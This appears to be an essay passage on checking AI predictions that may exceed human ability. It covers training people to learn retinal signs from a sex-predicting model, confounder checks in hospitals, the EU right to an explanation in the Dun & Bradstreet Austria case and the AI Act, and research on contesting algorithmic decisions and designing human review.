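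After training, people also performed at nearly the same level. The scores in each group had a standard deviation of about 4 points, and luck alone would produce about 5 if everyone were equally good. This suggests that the signs, rather than the learners' ability, set the limit. If all five signs were independent, the effects in the larger sample would allow someone to judge about 65% of pairs correctly. But the signs overlap, since an eye with more branches also has more meeting points. So people did slightly better than the signs alone would predict, and may have learned something else from the practice pairs.

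The study can't settle this, because it had no group that practised without hearing about the signs. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had no comparison group either. Other experiments suggest that it helps to point out what matters:

- Delavari and colleagues cite a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to require long experience. Novices who learned one simple distinguishing feature quickly did as well as professionals.
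- In *AI, Entrepreneurs, and Privacy* (2024), students studied faces labelled "entrepreneur" or "non-entrepreneur" for about ten minutes, without hearing what to look for. They were then right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, on a task where a model outperformed people.
- In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), people learning to tell two bird species apart scored 72.4% if their feedback included counterfactual explanations and 61.7% if it included no explanation. The difference could be due to chance, and the evidence that counterfactuals beat heat maps was weaker still.

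A newer system called DIFFusion generates altered images specifically to teach people subtle differences, including those between retinas. A sample peer review in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted reviewing, questions whether three minutes was long enough to study the more complex images.

### What the signs leave out

Delavari and colleagues point out that people did about as well after training as the model had, which they consider consistent with people having adopted all of the model's knowledge. But two students can both score 66% on a test by getting different questions right. A better test would check whether people and the model get the same pairs wrong.

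Even if people learned everything this model used, the best models use much more. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier attempt to predict sex from features that doctors could already measure, such as the angle of the vessels and the shape of the optic disc. It reached an area under the curve of 0.779, which is far below 0.97, although the scores are only roughly comparable because the studies used different photographs. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a more recent study of people on a Japanese island, still describes the features behind the models' predictions as elusive.

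The signs also don't fully agree with larger studies. *The German National Cohort*, which measured about 28,000 people, found slightly denser retinal vessels in women than in men. *OCT-Based Retinal Vasculature Analysis* found that women had wider arteries but narrower veins. Neither measured exactly what Delavari and colleagues did, so the findings could all be right, but it is too simple to say that men have more prominent vessels. The darker area around the optic disc in men has better support, because the earlier Japanese measurements also showed that women's retinas were brighter in green and blue light.

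The team has since applied part of the method to patients with retinal damage from diabetes. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. Two models trained to predict sex scored 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but say that the features behind the predictions remain unclear. They have not yet tested this idea on new patients.

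### Checking a verdict without a second opinion

The opening section showed that an objection from a weaker user can still be a good reason to look again. It is not a good reason if the user is guessing. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the user tosses a coin. They disagree in 500 of 1,000 cases, and the machine is wrong in 25 of those. That is 5%, the same as its error rate across all cases.

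Training changes this a little. On the usual bell-curve assumption, someone who picks the man's photograph in 66% of pairs would be right about 61% of the time with a single photograph. If she disagreed with a model that was right 78.6% of the time, the chance that the model was wrong would rise from 21% to 30%. That assumes their errors are independent, but she learned the signs she looks for from a similar model, so both might well be wrong about a woman with unusually many vessel branches.

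An independent check is much better evidence. The patient's record gives their sex, and a blood test shows whether their haemoglobin is low. A hospital that uses the machine to avoid blood tests won't want to test everyone, but it can test a random sample, including patients the machine classifies as healthy. This shows how often the machine is wrong about the hospital's own patients.

The hospital can also use the results to look for confounders. Suppose one clinic supplies photographs of 800 men and 200 women, and another supplies 200 men and 800 women. A model that only recognised each clinic's camera could be right 80% of the time without being able to tell men from women within either clinic. The hospital should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each clinic and camera.

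The same approach works for patients' traits. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* examined a score that predicts sex from measured features of the retina. The score's correlation with height was −0.40 across all 1,653 people, but 0.01 among men and −0.04 among women, so it tracked height only because men are taller on average.

A doctor can check the machine's result for a single patient by changing the photograph. If the machine reports low haemoglobin, she can photograph the patient again without eyeliner or with a different camera. A large change in the result would be a good reason to distrust it. If the result stays the same, she has ruled out one confounder but not the ones she hasn't thought of. She could also run the machine on computer-altered versions of the photograph, but Lang and colleagues warn that their method may not reliably explain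 an individual result.

Suppose a machine predicts from a retinal photograph that a healthy patient will develop dementia within ten years, and no other test can confirm it. The doctor can repeat the photograph and ask how often such predictions have come true for similar patients. If the answer is eight times in ten, she knows how much weight to give the warning, but she can't tell whether this patient is one of the two in ten for whom it is wrong. If the machine explained that it had detected a subtle pattern in the vessels, she couldn't check that either.

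## The legal right to an explanation and a human decision

A person who can't check a machine's conclusion herself may still have a legal right to question the organisation that relied on it. An important European Union case on this right began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy. The court papers call her CK.

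The credit check had to predict whether CK would pay her bills. Nothing suggests that it was superhuman, and the judgment doesn't compare its predictions with those of human assessors. The case matters because it gives people a way to question a machine's decision. The rules make no exception for machines that perform well, so someone with a complaint about a superhuman machine could use them too.

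### A good score and a refusal

The credit check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose any more because of its trade secrets.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had told CK her score and said that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this information showed that her credit standing was very good. The explanation therefore contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, which had found her unable to afford even €10 a month.

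In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had told CK too little, or had at least failed to justify withholding more. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK then took the city to court.

The Viennese court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could have used that list to check whether the explanation was true. But the list would involve other people's data, and the company regarded its method as secret, so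 the Viennese court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

### What the company had to explain

The rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 15(1)(h) | A person can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her, and about its consequences. |
| 22(1) | A person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. |
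| 22(2) | An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. |
| 22(3) | If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. |

The phone operator, not the credit company, refused CK, so the company might have replied that it had made no decision. But under an earlier ruling, from 2023, calculating a score already counts as a decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it, as Hoffmann (2023) explains in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*. Hoffmann adds that the ruling doesn't settle when a score stops being that influential or how anyone could prove it.

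In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because someone who doesn't understand a decision can't effectively contest it. It did so even though the word "explanation" is absent from Article 22 and appears only in a recital, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law.

The company therefore had to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to CK's data, however complex the calculation was. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. To give an invented example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. If the real assessment differed from the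 one with equal weights, the company also had to explain how it had reached the real one.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but the court did not give CK everything she would need to check one herself. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the Court of Justice ruled out such a blanket exclusion.

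This is a sensible compromise. A company can no longer end the discussion by declaring its method secret, and an official can examine evidence that CK can't. But CK may have to trust that official, who needs enough technical skill to notice if the explanation doesn't match the program. CK is still better off than Kasparov in 1997, who had to ask his opponent for Deep Blue's logs.

The Court of Justice leaves such disputes to the national court, which must decide them in line with the ruling, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Other authorities soon applied similar standards. LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, ordered a credit agency to explain which data affected a woman's score, how, and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence. A decision published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025) found that a company had broken Article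 22 merely by calculating a "RiskIndicator" automatically and passing it on. The company had also failed to tell the person that an automated decision existed, which made it hard to contest.

### Exams, X-rays and the AI Act

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If a teacher looks at a machine's grade and approves it, or a doctor reads a machine's diagnosis before choosing a treatment, the organisation can argue that a person made the decision. Someone challenging the decision could cite the 2023 ruling if the teacher or doctor relied heavily on the machine, but that ruling concerned credit, and courts may not extend it to schools and hospitals.

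The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap with a right to explanation that also applies when a person decides on the basis of a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't itself give her a right to human review or to contest the decision.

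It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. CK would not need it, but a student whose teacher approved the machine's grade might.

The right applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. One entry, quoted by Limante (2026), covers systems that "evaluate learning outcomes", which includes exam grading. A European student who failed an exam because of a machine's grade would have a good claim to an explanation. A low mark for homework probably wouldn't have a significant enough effect to qualify.

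According to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system can count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product or if it appears in Annex III. A program that reads X-rays is normally in the first group because it is a medical device. Annex III includes some health-related uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not ordinary diagnosis. A patient with a doubtful scan result will therefore usually have to rely on the GDPR, medical law or the hospital's complaints procedure.

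It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a school could argue that there are no high-risk systems to ask about until December 2027. The literal reading seems slightly stronger because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but a student who relies on it now should expect the school to dispute it.

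The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions with some exceptions, whereas the British Act generally permits them and keeps tight restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation still has to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

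A British phone company could therefore refuse a customer like CK automatically without first showing that one of the EU's exceptions applied. She would still have the right to object afterwards. The British approach relies more on the appeal, so it matters more whether she can find grounds for one.

### Why a reason may not be a ground

The Court of Justice assumes that an explanation helps people contest a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual kinds of explanation seldom give anyone sufficient grounds to overturn one. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts the refusal and asks what she could change to get one next time, such as paying off a debt. If she contests the refusal, she claims that the lender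 should have approved her as she was.

Their main example uses 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes/no questions, and looked for the smallest change that would reverse each refusal. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

This looks absurd, since borrowing more shouldn't make anyone a safer customer. The explanation shows that the model makes a mistake somewhere near this applicant, but not which decision is the mistake. The model may have been wrong to refuse 1,344, or its mistake may be that it would approve 1,382.

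A simplified version of another of their examples makes the point clearer. A bank wants to lend to people who have at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its model doubles every chance below 50%:

| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Applicant B | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

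Applicant A can truthfully complain that the bank approved applicant B, who is very like him. He has found a real fault in the model, but fixing it would mean refusing B as well.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of explanation. One, called LIME, estimates whether each piece of information pushed the result up or down. For the same loan applicant, it also showed that asking for more money helped. The other, called an anchor, gives a rule that was enough to settle the decision, such as refusing anyone with a poor current account who wants to borrow for more than 31 months. An applicant might reasonably object that the rule ignores large savings, but that wouldn't prove they would repay.

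### What would justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that a record is wrong. If a loan applicant's file lists someone else's unpaid debt, and the bank's model would approve the applicant without it, the bank can hardly defend the refusal by its own standards. The researchers recommend letting people see the data used to make decisions about them and see how a limited number of corrected values would affect the decision.

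Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given the submitted text alone, but the new evidence may overturn it. A model with a fixed list of inputs can't take a version history into account, so a person usually has to judge how strongly it supports the student.

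Their remaining proposal relies on disagreement between models. A developer who repeats the same training process with different random starting values will get models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some people. Suppose 40 out of 100 of these models would approve an applicant for a loan and 60 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

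This is useful, but it is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. The 40% is the chance of error before anyone knows which model the bank picked. Once that model has refused her, the refusal is right if she is a bad risk, even though 40 models would have approved her. The disagreement shows that her case is close, which is a good reason for a person to look at it, but like the odd loan amount, it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

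Other technical work on contesting has a similar limit. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) calculate how much the weight of each argument would have to change to produce a desired result. Their calculation can show a person what she would need to argue for, but not whether she would be right.

### The case for explaining anyway

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the usual case for explanations, which is that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they can't see why it was taken. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument doesn't refute this, because an explanation that doesn't prove a mistake can still show someone where to look for proof.

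The invented explanation that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer doesn't, on its own, show that the company was wrong. But it could lead her to check her file and find her move-in date recorded as six months ago, when she has lived there for six years. That error would give her strong grounds for reversing the decision. Without the explanation, she might have spent her time proving her income. An explanation also helps her identify new evidence to submit, because she can't know what the model left out until she knows what it used.

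The odd loan amount is also better evidence than it first seems. If asking for more money never makes an applicant a better risk, the bank should approve both amounts, refuse both, or approve only the smaller one. Refusing the smaller amount, 1,344, is wrong in two of those three cases. The cases may not be equally likely, so this doesn't prove the refusal was wrong, but the applicant could reasonably ask for a review.

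The example is also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the applicant whose refusal was easiest to reverse, and they let the tree grow without limit, which made it unreliable. It classified 68% of the test applicants correctly. Since 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, a bank that approved everyone would have done slightly better. A good model should produce fewer absurd-looking explanations. This doesn't affect the logical argument, but it makes the example a poor guide to how common such explanations will be in practice.

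Freiesleben and colleagues disagree with the Court of Justice less than their paper's title suggests. They object to relying on a few standard methods of explanation, but accept that these can be a starting point for contesting a decision. The court uses "explanation" more broadly, to include which data the company used. They mainly disagree about the court's suggestion that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. If CK's own data are correct and she has no way to try other values or submit new evidence, such an explanation could satisfy the court and still leave her with no grounds to contest the decision.

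Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give her more than that. Her right to see and correct her personal data is fairly secure, and her right to give her point of view could include submitting new evidence. Their claim that she is also entitled to try out the model, or to learn how often similar models disagree about her, is more speculative. A bank would have to maintain many models to tell her how often they disagree. Letting applicants try out different values could reveal trade secrets and help dishonest applicants find out which false answers would get them a loan.

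### A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine

Article 22 of the GDPR provides for human intervention but doesn't specify how the reviewer should decide. This is a problem if the machine is better at the task. As the opening section explained, overruling a machine improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. A reviewer who repeats the machine's task with the same information will often not meet that condition.

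In an invented example, 200 people appeal against a refusal, and 40 of the refusals are wrong. One reviewer reads the same file as the machine and is right 70% of the time. A second reviewer keeps the machine's decision unless the applicant proves that a record is wrong or supplies important new evidence. Of the 40 people wrongly refused, 20 can do so, and 5 of the other 160 bring evidence that misleads the second reviewer.

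| Review | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Judges the same file again | 28 | 48 | 60 |
| Asks for an error or new evidence | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The first reviewer corrects more of the machine's mistakes but makes the results worse overall. The second does better without being any better at predicting who will repay, because the applicant supplied information the machine didn't have. Real applicants might find proof harder to get or easier to fake. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their approach works best when both sides want the right answer, but an applicant who knows she can't repay may still want the loan.

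The GDPR also gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected. If CK's objection leads the credit company to correct her address record, her next application should benefit too. But the correction doesn't change how the program treats other customers unless the company checks whether the same error affects them.

In *How AI can learn from the law* (2023), Glenn Cohen and colleagues propose that the machine make the first decision in every case and that human experts review only the decisions someone contests. The paper borrows the idea from courts of appeal and applies it mainly to medicine. Reviewers can then spend their time on a small number of cases and consider circumstances that are hard to quantify. The proposal fits the second reviewer in the table much better than the first.

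It would also avoid some of the problems of asking people to check everything, as happened with the graders in an earlier section, who had less than 15 seconds per answer. A reviewer with one contested case can read the file properly and start with the objection. She could assess the new evidence before seeing the machine's score, which should make her less likely to repeat any mistake it made.

But the design depends on people appealing when the machine is wrong. Some won't know that a machine was involved, and others won't have the time, money or confidence to object. In Texas, a $50 fee put off some parents. Appeals also tend to correct mistaken refusals and grades that are too low, because hardly anyone complains about a loan she can't afford to repay or a grade that is too high.

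In medicine this could be dangerous. A patient whom a machine wrongly flags for cancer will probably ask for a second opinion, but a patient whose cancer it misses gets good news and has no reason to appeal. A hospital that relied on appeals to bring in doctors would therefore also need them to check a random sample of the scans the machine had cleared, and to follow up those patients later.
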